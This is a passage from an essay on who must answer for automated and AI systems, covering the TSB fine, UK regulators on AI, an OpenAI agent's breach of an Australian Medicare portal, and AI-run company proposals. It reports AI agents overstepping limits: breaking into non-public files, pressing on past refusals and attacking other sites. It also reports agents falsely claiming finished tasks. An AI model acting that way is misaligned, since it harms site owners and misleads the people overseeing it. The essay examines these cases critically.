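The fine was 15% of his annual income of £777,356.86, or £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. The regulator did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The two regulators together fined TSB itself £48.65 million, according to a Bank of England news release. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that the bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

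Abarca's case complicates Kiener's objection that a declaration is useless if the person is at fault anyway. If Abarca had run TSB's marketing, accepting SABIS's letter at face value would not have been a failure on his part, since nobody would have expected him to investigate it. He was at fault because he neglected duties that came with the post he had accepted. So taking the post did not make him blameworthy, but it determined what he could later be blameworthy for. Champagne and Tonkens were right that accepting a role matters, but it does not make a careful commander blameworthy, as they wanted it to.

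### Reasonable steps and strict answerability

The reasonable-steps standard is based on fault. The Prudential Regulation Authority asked whether Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position, given the size and risk of the project. Several ways of doing the job can therefore be acceptable, and a manager does not break the rule merely because things go wrong. Strict answerability does not depend on fault, so the two standards can give different results if the facts at TSB are changed.

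| How Abarca supervises SABIS | What the platform does | Reasonable-steps rule | Strict answerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carelessly, as the regulator found | Fails | He breaks the rule | He owes an answer and may deserve blame |
| Carefully | Fails anyway | He does not break the rule | He still owes an answer, without blame |
| Carelessly | Works | He may break the rule, though the regulator might never notice | He has no harm to answer for |

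In the second row, 1.9 million customers would be just as badly off, but the rule would give the regulator no ground for a penalty, though in practice it might still ask Abarca for an account. The regulator opened its investigation into him because of the disruption and his position, and only then found out whether he had been careless. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. Regulators under the regime therefore come close to strict answerability in deciding whom to question, but must find fault before they punish.

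Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that every consequential decision about AI should have a named owner, including the decision to give agents their standing instructions. When something goes badly wrong, they want the review to judge the decision, not its outcome. They mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. A bank executive fined for every failure would have a similar motive to refuse useful changes, or to refuse the post.

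Having to answer creates less of this motive, because a careful manager can give a good answer. The regulator's inquiry could have produced such an answer for TSB's customers, but the regime did not require anyone to give them one.

The case does not settle how far a manager answers for other people's mistakes. Macfarlanes notes that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board, and wonders whether regulators will one day hold senior managers liable for their subordinates' misconduct. If regulators did so regardless of how well the manager supervised, the regime would move towards the blank cheque.

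### Senior managers and AI

Britain has no rules written specifically for AI in finance, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so regulators supervise it through existing ones such as this regime. Parliament's Treasury Committee questioned the regulators about this approach in October 2025. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale of the FCA said that firms were adopting AI cautiously because "somebody is on the hook". He did not think a new senior post for AI was necessary. He also said that "I did not understand it" is not a defence, because managers should understand what they deploy or at least what they want it to achieve.

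Other evidence at the same hearing shows how demanding that standard is. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England reported a survey in which only 34% of managements felt they fully grasped the complexity of their models. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said nobody fully understands what happens inside such models. He thought firms need more understanding when the stakes are higher, so a trading agent requires more than a research assistant, and a use with serious risks requires almost complete understanding. A manager might then have to avoid high-stakes uses altogether, or rely on limits, tests and a switch that stops the system.

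Chris Coghlan, a member of the committee, recalled auditing an investment bank's models of mortgage-backed debt in 2007 without any idea what was in them. Hall replied that those models depended on an assumption that American mortgages would not all default together. The firms that lost heavily had got this wrong and had not realised how much depended on it. A senior manager would not have needed to follow the mathematics to ask what would happen if the assumption failed.

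Abarca's fine supports this view of what a manager has to understand. He did not need to know how the platform worked, but he did need to know which of SABIS's assurances were based on finished tests and which were only hopes. A manager responsible for an AI system would likewise need to know what a report of success is based on, particularly if the system wrote the report. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, which suggests that a bank manager who passed such a report to her board without checking its basis would be repeating Abarca's mistake.

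With AI, the executive would have to ask for confirmation more often. SABIS's letter was out of date within a fortnight, by which time the remaining tests had ended. Mutton said that one of the hardest things about AI models is knowing when they have changed. A confirmation is of little use if the model has changed since it was given.

Geale's claim that the regime makes firms careful is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. About 70% of the uses that firms reported in the survey had little impact on their business, which fits his account. But firms could also be cautious because a bad system would cost them money and damage their reputation, as Mutton suggested. Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management did not understand its AI well enough. However, the FCA had acted against a provider of short-term, high-cost credit that did not adequately understand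 its algorithm, so it has some experience of enforcing the standard.

The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. The committee published the official replies in April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), one of the FCA's points was that its 2024 update had set out how the existing rules, including the senior managers regime, apply to AI. This tells managers that they are responsible for AI, which the committee already knew, but not how much they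 need to understand it.

### The regime under the five questions

The regime's great strength is that it names the person who must answer in advance. After the migration, customers could have blamed the board, SABIS, any of 85 subcontractors or the consultants who had written more than forty reports for TSB. This abundance of responsibility did not stop the regulator, because TSB's own documents recorded who was in charge of the supplier. Even so, Abarca and another senior manager shared the duty to comply with the outsourcing rules. Responsibility for AI may be harder to divide. When the committee's chair suggested that the chief executive and chief risk officer would mainly be accountable, Geale said that it could also be the head of a business unit, depending on where the system was.

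The regulator had the power to question Abarca, and its aim was to protect the bank's soundness and the stability of the financial system. Before the migration, the board could question him too. The customers had suffered most, but the regime gave them no such power. They can read the final notice, which is clear and detailed, but it gives the regulator's reasons for fining him. His own reasons for trusting SABIS appear only as a sentence in an attestation. Jake Moffatt had the opposite problem. He could bring Air Canada before a tribunal but could not find a person there who could give reasons.

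It was fair that Abarca had to answer for how he supervised a supplier over two years, because he had made those choices himself. For many customers, this was probably also the right thing to explain. A customer locked out of her account wanted to know why the bank had gone ahead, and she would not have learned that from hearing about a configuration fault. A customer whose payment an AI system had wrongly blocked might want a fuller explanation, and her bank's senior manager would be no better able to give it than the letting agency's director was.

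He had access to the reasons he needed. The letter was in the bank's electronic records, he had signed the attestation, and he could have asked SABIS for more at any time. He could not see the subcontractors' work, and the regulator treated this as something he should have fixed. By the same reasoning, it would be a failing to deploy an AI agent whose records nobody at the bank can interpret. Baum and colleagues hold the leader with her email agent to the same standard.

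Abarca could also have acted on what he found, unlike the woman in the lorry whose steering wheel is connected to nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Abarca's power meets that standard, because the Prudential Regulation Authority credits him with a leading part in postponing the first attempt. The case also shows that a named person with real authority can still let a bad decision through if he accepts someone else's word for the facts.

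The bank paid the customers' redress, and Abarca's fine did nothing to repair the harm to them. He had given up his senior function in August 2019, so he could no longer change anything at TSB when the regulator published its findings, almost five years after the migration. An AI system that screened payments would probably have gone through many versions in that time, and whoever answered for it would be explaining software the bank had already replaced.

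## The Medicare breach: executives questioned about what their AI agent did

Britain's rules had settled who would answer for TSB's supplier before the migration began. Australia had no such rules for AI developers in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government health website. OpenAI's executives had to answer afterwards to anyone who was able to question them.

In an internal test, OpenAI gave the agent a research question about public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent went to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, and got into files that were not open to the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the agent as an internal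 one without the safeguards usual in public models.

The breach did little harm. The portal held non-sensitive statistics, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached credentials either, though Dinheiro Vivo lists them among what it consulted. Because there was so little harm to compensate, OpenAI mainly owed Australians an explanation of its conduct, which makes the breach a good test of answerability.

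Many of the dates below come from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

- 18 June: The agent opens the files. In Australia it is already early on 19 June.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach. The team found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.
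- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- About 19 September: The news reaches the prime minister's office.
- 24 September: Albanese announces the breach in New York.
- 6 October: Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appears before a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

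### Reasons, apologies and refusals

The committee's twelve members come from the Labor and Liberal parties and the independents, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon told them he wanted "to begin with an apology", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. The table sorts the main questions Australians asked OpenAI, at the hearing and outside it.

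| Subject | What Australians asked | OpenAI's reply | Kind of reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The act | Why did the agent open the files? | It was looking up answers for a test and did things that OpenAI did not intend | An explanation, then an apology |
| Precautions | What has OpenAI changed? | It now monitors models in training as they run | A remedy |
| Response | Why did Australia hear so late? | OpenAI wanted to know more of the facts first | A reason, which Kwon gave up |
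| Response | Why did nobody contact a minister? | Staff saw a technical matter | A reason, which Kwon gave up |
| Response | What did Sam Altman, the chief executive, have to say? | He spoke to Albanese by telephone and declined to appear in Sydney | Private, then refused |

Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to state why its agents had breached several sites, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. An OpenAI spokesperson had already said that the company's models were trying to look up statistics about Australia and "took actions we did not intend", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. This explains how the breach came about, but nobody has tried to justify it, and presumably nobody at OpenAI thinks a figure for skin medicines is worth breaking into a government's files for. Kwon told the committee that the breach was accidental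 and should not have happened.

An accident can excuse people who took proper care, so OpenAI's precautions mattered a great deal. Kwon's replies were mostly about what the company had done since the breach. An alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It had also raised the share of its computing power used for alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, to a "low double-digit percentage".

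None of this explains why OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards onto the internet in June, apparently with nobody watching it, and *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Information Age's account of the hearing, gives no reason either. Somebody must have had one. Perhaps researchers wanted to see what the model would do without restraints, or thought that watching every run would cost too much. A person could defend or withdraw reasons like these before a committee.

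Kwon also suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites. He is probably right, since other people may send out such agents on purpose, and the minister responsible had already asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. But the portal's weakness doesn't reduce what OpenAI has to answer for. As with Carol and Dan, two parties can each be fully responsible for the same harm.

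The committee got its best answers about the delay. In September OpenAI said it had taken time to report the breach because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This justification seemed reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. By October Kwon was using the same fact to explain a mistake, and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". It did so in the next case, alerting the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. A large part of answering for a decision is openly giving up a bad reason and acting on a better one.

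His other reason was weaker. When the committee asked why nobody had gone straight to ministers, Kwon said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This explains why they did not call a minister, but not why they wrote to an inbox for public tips, which the agency's security staff checked in a "daily sweep". Kwon conceded that this was "not good enough" either.

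### Whether anyone could answer for the act

On the judgment-based view, nobody at OpenAI is answerable for the agent's opening the files, because the agent was not applying anybody's judgment about the portal. People at the company are answerable only for deploying the agent and for the risks they accepted when they did.

Strict answerability goes further, because under it the people in charge of the test owe Services Australia an answer for the break-in itself, and would owe one even if they had been careful. OpenAI's decision to run the agent helped cause the breach, and anyone who runs such agents on the open internet plausibly has a duty to guard against break-ins. Kwon's statement that the breach should not have happened is such an answer. It is short, but the lorry driver's answer to the parents may be just as short.

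Australians have more to ask about than the parents do, however, because the agent carried on after the portal refused it. Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which is how people describe somebody who has made a choice. Australians naturally want to know why the agent did not stop, and no OpenAI officer can explain that from memory, because none was present when it happened.

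Records can sometimes provide information that executives can't. OpenAI discovered the breach only by searching its records of past runs, and a close reading of the Medicare agent's records might show whether it recognized the refusals as refusals. That could help explain what the agent did, but it wouldn't justify it, and experiments on other models give reason to doubt that an agent's recorded reasons are always the ones that led it to act. Outsiders can do this work only if they get the records, which the company holds.

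A committee that heard only about the agent's motives would learn a lot about the model but not about who had let it run. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) on the Hugging Face attack, one expert warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way of moving responsibility away from the institutions behind the AI.

### What the delay did to those entitled to ask

For twelve weeks nobody in Australia could question OpenAI about the breach, because nobody there knew of it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Services Australia had standing to demand an answer from June, but it could not decide whether to use that power until OpenAI chose to tell it about the breach. The parents in Williams's example know that a lorry has hit their child, so they can decide whether to demand an answer.

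The delay also left the agency unprotected. Its staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a weakness, which someone with worse intentions could have exploited in the meantime. The delay affected the government's dealings with OpenAI too. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman in California in early September to discuss working together on AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks, but the company had not formally told the government.

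After the government learned of the breach, the public waited another two weeks to hear about it. Services Australia spent part of that time confirming the breach, and OpenAI had given much the same reason for its own delay. The released messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to.

Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. That may well be true, but the claim depends on a search by the same company that would have to answer for a breach.

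### The rules that Australia plans

Companies in Australia now decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes, and a duty to report would take that choice away. The United States has no law requiring disclosure either, Fortune (2026) reports, but the European Union's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe. Under a 15-day limit running from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell Canberra by 27 August, before Marles met Altman.

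A deadline mainly helps whoever receives the report. After OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, the European Commission confirmed it had received a report from the company but would not say when. The wiki's users could not tell from this whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a cautious recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is sensible when only the company may know that anything has happened, as long as companies that report still have to answer questions.

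The review also recommended considering a new crime. HeadTopics reports that the breach broke no current law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, the proposed offence would apply when a company's model engages in harmful activity and the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Like the rule for British bank executives, it would make punishment depend on fault without requiring that anybody directed the act. A prosecutor would have to ask why OpenAI ran the agent as it did, and describing its new alarm would no longer be a sufficient answer.

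### The five questions in Sydney

OpenAI chose Kwon to answer questions. He was senior enough to apologise for the company and commit it to new rules, but he introduced his explanation of why nobody had contacted ministers with "I think", because the reasons were other people's. He could reject those reasons on the company's behalf, but he could not say at first hand why anyone had held them. Only Altman can say whether he knew of the breach when he met Marles.

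The committee questioned OpenAI on behalf of a public that has little power to do so itself. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and most of them have no parliament to question it for them. MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026) reports that two members of Congress asked Altman for a briefing on the Hugging Face attack, but what he says in a briefing may never reach anyone else. Disclosure has been similarly limited in Australia. OpenAI said it was giving the affected organizations technical information for their investigations. The prime minister's department ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia itself, and the government published the recommendations but not the findings. Australians may therefore be unable to read OpenAI's fullest account of what its agent did.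 They learned about their own government's delays because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents.

It was fair to question Kwon about the precautions and the response instead of each step the agent took, but he needed records to answer well. OpenAI says it is spending more than half a million US dollars a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. The search may show everything the agents did, but it is much less likely to show who decided to test this agent without the usual safeguards and what they thought might go wrong. That will be in the company's emails and minutes, if anywhere, and the committee could ask for those as Payman asked for the government's.

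Kwon could also promise changes and expect the company to make them, which Luna could not do for the dismissed worker. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and is setting up an Australian task force on managing the risks of more capable AI. The early evidence on these changes is mixed. The hack that OpenAI promptly reported to New South Wales came in the same week as the apology, so the company had become quicker to admit break-ins but had not yet stopped them.

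## AI-run companies: what one required human can answer for

OpenAI has executives it could send to Sydney, but Delaware is considering a kind of company that could trade without directors, officers or employees. An AI agent would manage it. According to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, the company would still need one human. Anyone with a question about its decisions would presumably ask that person, so it matters what he or she would have to know and could do.

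### What Delaware's draft would create

Delaware's company law matters well beyond the state, which in 2022 was home to 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, according to the law firm Fasken's briefing *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution to develop an AI "sandbox", in which companies test new technology under supervision while the state relaxes some of its rules (Delaware Governor's Office, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*). In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent, and Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware.

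In July, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes laws and regulations into AI systems.

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with a single owner, called the member, and a manager that must be an AI agent. The manager would run the business and document every action in a signed record. An AIC could make contracts, own property, sue and be sued, and pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

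At first AICs could exist only inside the sandbox. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide whom to admit. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole Act would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it. Read literally, the draft also stops an AIC from dealing with ordinary people during a test, because it allows tests only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. The nurse therefore could not apply to an AIC for a flat, but an AIC could still harm people it has no dealings with, for example if its lorry hit a pedestrian.

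The bill needs votes from three-fifths of all members in each house because it imposes a tax. On 30 November, Fasken reported that the bill was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. If it passes, the scheme must start within six months.

### Who the human is

The draft makes the single human hard to identify. Its company chapter allows the member to be an individual, but its sandbox chapter accepts only entities as applicants and requires the applicant to become the member. So as long as the sandbox is the only way to form an AIC, another company or a similar body will own every one.

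That leaves two individuals, the point of contact the applicant names for the committee and the "member representative" the member designates to act on its behalf. One person could apparently hold both posts, but her position would be very different from the member's.

| | Must do | Must know | Can be liable for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member (an entity, in the sandbox) | Put in enough cash and keep the AIC adequately capitalized; appoint the AI manager; be able to shut it down; report adverse events; keep the records for two years after the test | Enough to summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training | Missing capital; fraud or wilful violation of law; business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose; payouts that it knew left too little capital |
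| Member representative (an individual) | Act for the member when it wants her to; receive legal papers; accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts | Nothing specified | Nothing merely because of her post, though anyone who signs an official filing answers for statements she knows to be false |

Someone suing over an AIC's conduct cannot hold the member liable by showing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time. Adequately capitalized means it had enough money to keep operating and pay its debts, plus a margin set by the Secretary of State. The draft does not state how large the margin should be.

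The member can change the agent's training, rewrite the agreement that the agent must follow, and close the company. But it owes its duties of loyalty and care to the AIC, not to anyone the AIC harms, and it has little reason to read the manager's records closely. The "should have known" standard protects outsiders when the member ignores illegal conduct or business outside the stated purpose. It does not help with badly made decisions that are lawful and within that purpose, which include many of the decisions people want to question.

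People who deal with an AIC would receive the member's name and contact details and learn how to complain to the state, but they would not be told who can explain the AIC's actions. Only the member has a right to see the AIC's records, and the records that the state collects are not public.

### Why anyone wants a new kind of company

The main argument for the proposal is that AI agents will do business anyway. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite a 2023 essay, co-written by Nay, which argued that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Patibanda-Sanchez has also said that an AI probably could not start a limited liability company in Delaware because the state's rules require "human touches," as Government Technology quotes her. Both statements may be true, since starting a company is different from running one. But nobody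 can be sure what a court would decide, and the other party to a transaction bears part of that uncertainty.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach argues that existing law cannot close the accountability gap that agents create. He thinks the law needs ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused a harm and establish who authorised what, and that money must be available where the risks are significant. An AIC would meet all these needs, at least on paper, because it would have a registration number, signed records, a stated purpose and minimum capital. Delaware does not require an ordinary limited liability company to hold minimum capital.

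The draft also addresses a difficulty for people who sue an AI-run company. Much of the law depends on what somebody knew or intended, and the company could reply that nobody knew or intended anything. Under the draft, the agent and the AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its abilities and training, and the agent is presumed to have intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. If List and Pettit are right that a company can be responsible in its own name, these presumptions make that responsibility easier to prove in court.

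A presumed intention is still not a reason anyone can defend. Suppose an AIC cancels a small supplier's contract and ruins the supplier. The supplier may win damages, as Moffatt did, without ever learning why somebody thought it acceptable to let software cancel contracts that way.

Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the purpose is to protect owners. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* quotes her: "We're trying to define where exactly liability lands." According to Fasken, advocates say that regulators need evidence from supervised tests and that refusing to act would push the business offshore. Delaware's Secretary of State has indicated that income from AICs is also part of the rationale. Fasken puts the fees and taxes from companies registered in the state at more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue.

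### Comer's charge

In late October James Comer, the Republican chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about the plan by 9 November. He wanted material going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs". In the letter, quoted in WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*, he warns that AICs could "protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also suspects that hidden interests could use the rules to keep competitors out. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the scheme wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building it. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

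Limited liability alone does not prove Comer right, because shareholders of ordinary companies have it too. But when an ordinary company does harm, people can sue, question, dismiss or prosecute its directors and employees. Fasken reports the critics' argument that these consequences restrain people, as do their consciences and professional duties. An AIC would keep the owners' protection but remove the directors and employees who can be held responsible.

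How much a victim loses would depend on the capital requirement. If an AIC held $1 million and caused $5 million of damage within its stated purpose, without fraud or illegality, $4 million might go unpaid unless it had insurance. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an "overly generous liability shield", TechRadar reports. A larger capital requirement or compulsory insurance would cover much of the shortfall but leave the supplier's question unanswered.

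### Who would go to prison

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to his plan in June. A human chief executive can fear for herself as well as for the company. Harari wrote, in a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026), that an AI chief executive would be purely corporate and that "it is unclear what kind of sanctions could keep it in check". He added that it would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for such an entity is death. Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm discussing his article, observed that such an entity cannot go to prison.

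Harari assumes that the AI would care whether its company survived. Luna's position at Andon Market suggests that it might not. If it doesn't, the threat of bankruptcy would not restrain it, because sanctions only work if they fall on somebody who minds them.

Delaware's draft leaves the criminal law in force, so prosecutors could still charge a person who used an AIC to commit fraud. The difficult case is a crime that no person ordered or knew about. A court might convict and fine the company, but it would have nobody to imprison. Adding a human director would not change this much, because courts do not usually imprison directors for crimes they knew nothing about through no fault of their own. A law could make the director guilty whatever she did, but that would be another blank cheque like the commander's. The reasonable-steps rule for British bank executives would be fairer, but it works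 only if she can take steps to prevent the crime.

Milei replied to Harari that a legal category makes AI-run firms easier to regulate. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* quotes him as writing that the category "does not mean launching the Judgment Day of Terminator". A regulator is certainly better off with a registered company than with an anonymous program, but Harari worries about what the regulator can do to that company after finding it.

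### The humans that Argentina and Britain keep

Milei's bill gives humans a larger role than his slogan suggests. He sent it to Congress in May to replace a 1972 law, and The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes it as letting AI agents own a company with no shareholders. That description is hard to reconcile with the first article of the government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), which still defines a company as one or more persons who undertake to contribute to it. Those persons may be other companies.

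The most autonomous form of company in the bill runs on blockchain software. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* calls it a Decentralized Autonomous Operational Company. Article 260 requires this form to have human administrators and puts their appointment and departure on the public register. The administrators are liable for intentional harm, for abusing their powers and for breaking the law, the company's statutes or their instructions. The promoter, who founds the company, is liable for its early obligations, but only until registration. Where money-laundering rules apply, the company also needs a human compliance officer. In July the bill's outcome in Congress was still undecided.

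In Britain, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The rule ensures that someone has legal duties, but she owes them to the company, not to its customers. It does not require her to understand the software that runs the business, or limit how many other companies she can direct. An AI-run company could satisfy it with a director who reads one summary a year, although she might then breach her duty of care.

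### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a human can also make things worse. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how responsibility for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

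One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed, and they made the accident worse by reducing the emergency cooling. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed them. The panel's designers were further from the scene and less visible.

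Crumple zones can form without anyone planning them, because investigators begin with whoever was at the controls, as the legal process did with the operator of Uber's test car. But a law that demands one human per company could produce them on purpose, because the cheapest way to comply is to hire someone who will sign anything and ask no questions. That person could have as little control over the company as the woman in the driverless lorry has with a steering wheel connected to nothing.

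Another Argentine bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, shows how easily this can happen to a well-meant rule. It would require every "automated company" to appoint a human who lives in Argentina and answers for the lawful operation of its system, including its tax, employment and consumer duties. The company must keep records that allow an audit of its important automated decisions. Yet the articles on automated companies do not give the responsible human access to those records or the power to change or stop the system. A careless company could therefore comply with these articles without providing either.

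### 40,000 decisions a month

Even a person with every power she needs has limited time. Suppose a firm's AI agents make 40,000 decisions a month about refunds, bookings and applications. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 3,333 hours, or about 21 full-time people working 160 hours a month. Few firms would adopt AI agents if they had to employ that many reviewers.

Answering only the people who object takes much less time. If 2% of the decisions are challenged and each challenge takes half an hour, the firm needs 400 hours to answer 800 challenges, which is work for two and a half people. One person can answer 320 challenges, or 0.8% of the decisions.

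The result depends heavily on how many people object and how good the records are. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the records are poor and each answer takes two hours, because somebody must piece together what the agents did and ask the supplier for help.

| Share of decisions challenged | Challenges a month | People needed with good records | People needed with poor records |
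| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 200 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8% | 320 | 1 | 4 |
| 2% | 800 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 12.5 | 50 |

With good records, answering challenges takes less work than reviewing every decision if people challenge fewer than about 17% of them. With poor records the threshold is about 4%, so a firm that has 5% of its decisions challenged would have done less work by reviewing them all. One person with poor records can answer only 80 challenges a month, or 0.2% of the decisions. If the records are missing, extra hours do not help.

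Half an hour is also a guess. It may be enough for a refund, but a dismissal like the one at Andon Market could easily take a day, which would limit one person to 20 a month.

A low challenge rate may not mean that few people were wronged. People do not object to decisions they never hear about, and the student whose supervisor's email agent kept refusing him might not have dared to object. A firm could also reach 0.8% by hiding its complaint form. If the agents are wrong in 1% of cases, they wrong 400 people a month, which is more than one person could answer even if nobody else complained. The rate could also rise quickly if customers had their own AI agents that objected to every refusal for free.

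Good records save time when many challenges concern the same rule. Suppose that 600 of the 800 challenges do, and that checking whether the rule applied and sending a common explanation takes five minutes each. Those take 50 hours and the other 200 take 100 hours at the full half-hour, so one person can answer all 800 in a month. The common explanation is a proper answer to the 600 people because the same reason applies to all of them, but it would be an evasion for the other 200, whose cases the rule did not settle.

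She could also let an AI system draft her replies and approve them after a minute's reading. She would then be in the same position as the 21 reviewers, but with less time, and the person who complained would receive a reply under her name with reasons that were not hers and might not be anyone's.

### Three designs for the required human

A law that requires one human can therefore give that person very different roles. She might only own the company, like a Delaware member who is an individual. She might be a registered contact, like Delaware's member representative or the contact person whom the second Argentine bill requires for blockchain-based organizations. Or she might be an officer who sets the agents' instructions, holds the records and can halt or reverse decisions. The Delaware draft does not require such an officer, though its member has many of the powers the officer would need.

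| | Owner only | Registered contact | Officer with authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is asked? | The owner, if people can find her | A named person with an address | A named person who made the relevant choices |
| Who may ask? | Mainly creditors and courts | Authorities and anyone with legal papers to serve | Regulators, and the people affected if the law gives them the right |
| What is the answer about? | Why she funded this business | Whether the complaint arrived | The instructions, the precautions and how a decision fits them |
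| Which reasons can she reach? | Her own reasons for investing | None of her own | Her reasons for the instructions, and records of what the agents did |
| What can she change or repair? | She can add money or close the company | Nothing | She can reverse a decision, change an instruction or stop the agents |

The contact does well on the first question and badly on the others. She is useful, since Services Australia and Jake Moffatt could both have used a reliable address. But if the law also makes her responsible for what the company does, she becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions she did not control. It would be safer to limit her duty to passing on messages and getting replies, and to penalize her only for failing to do that.

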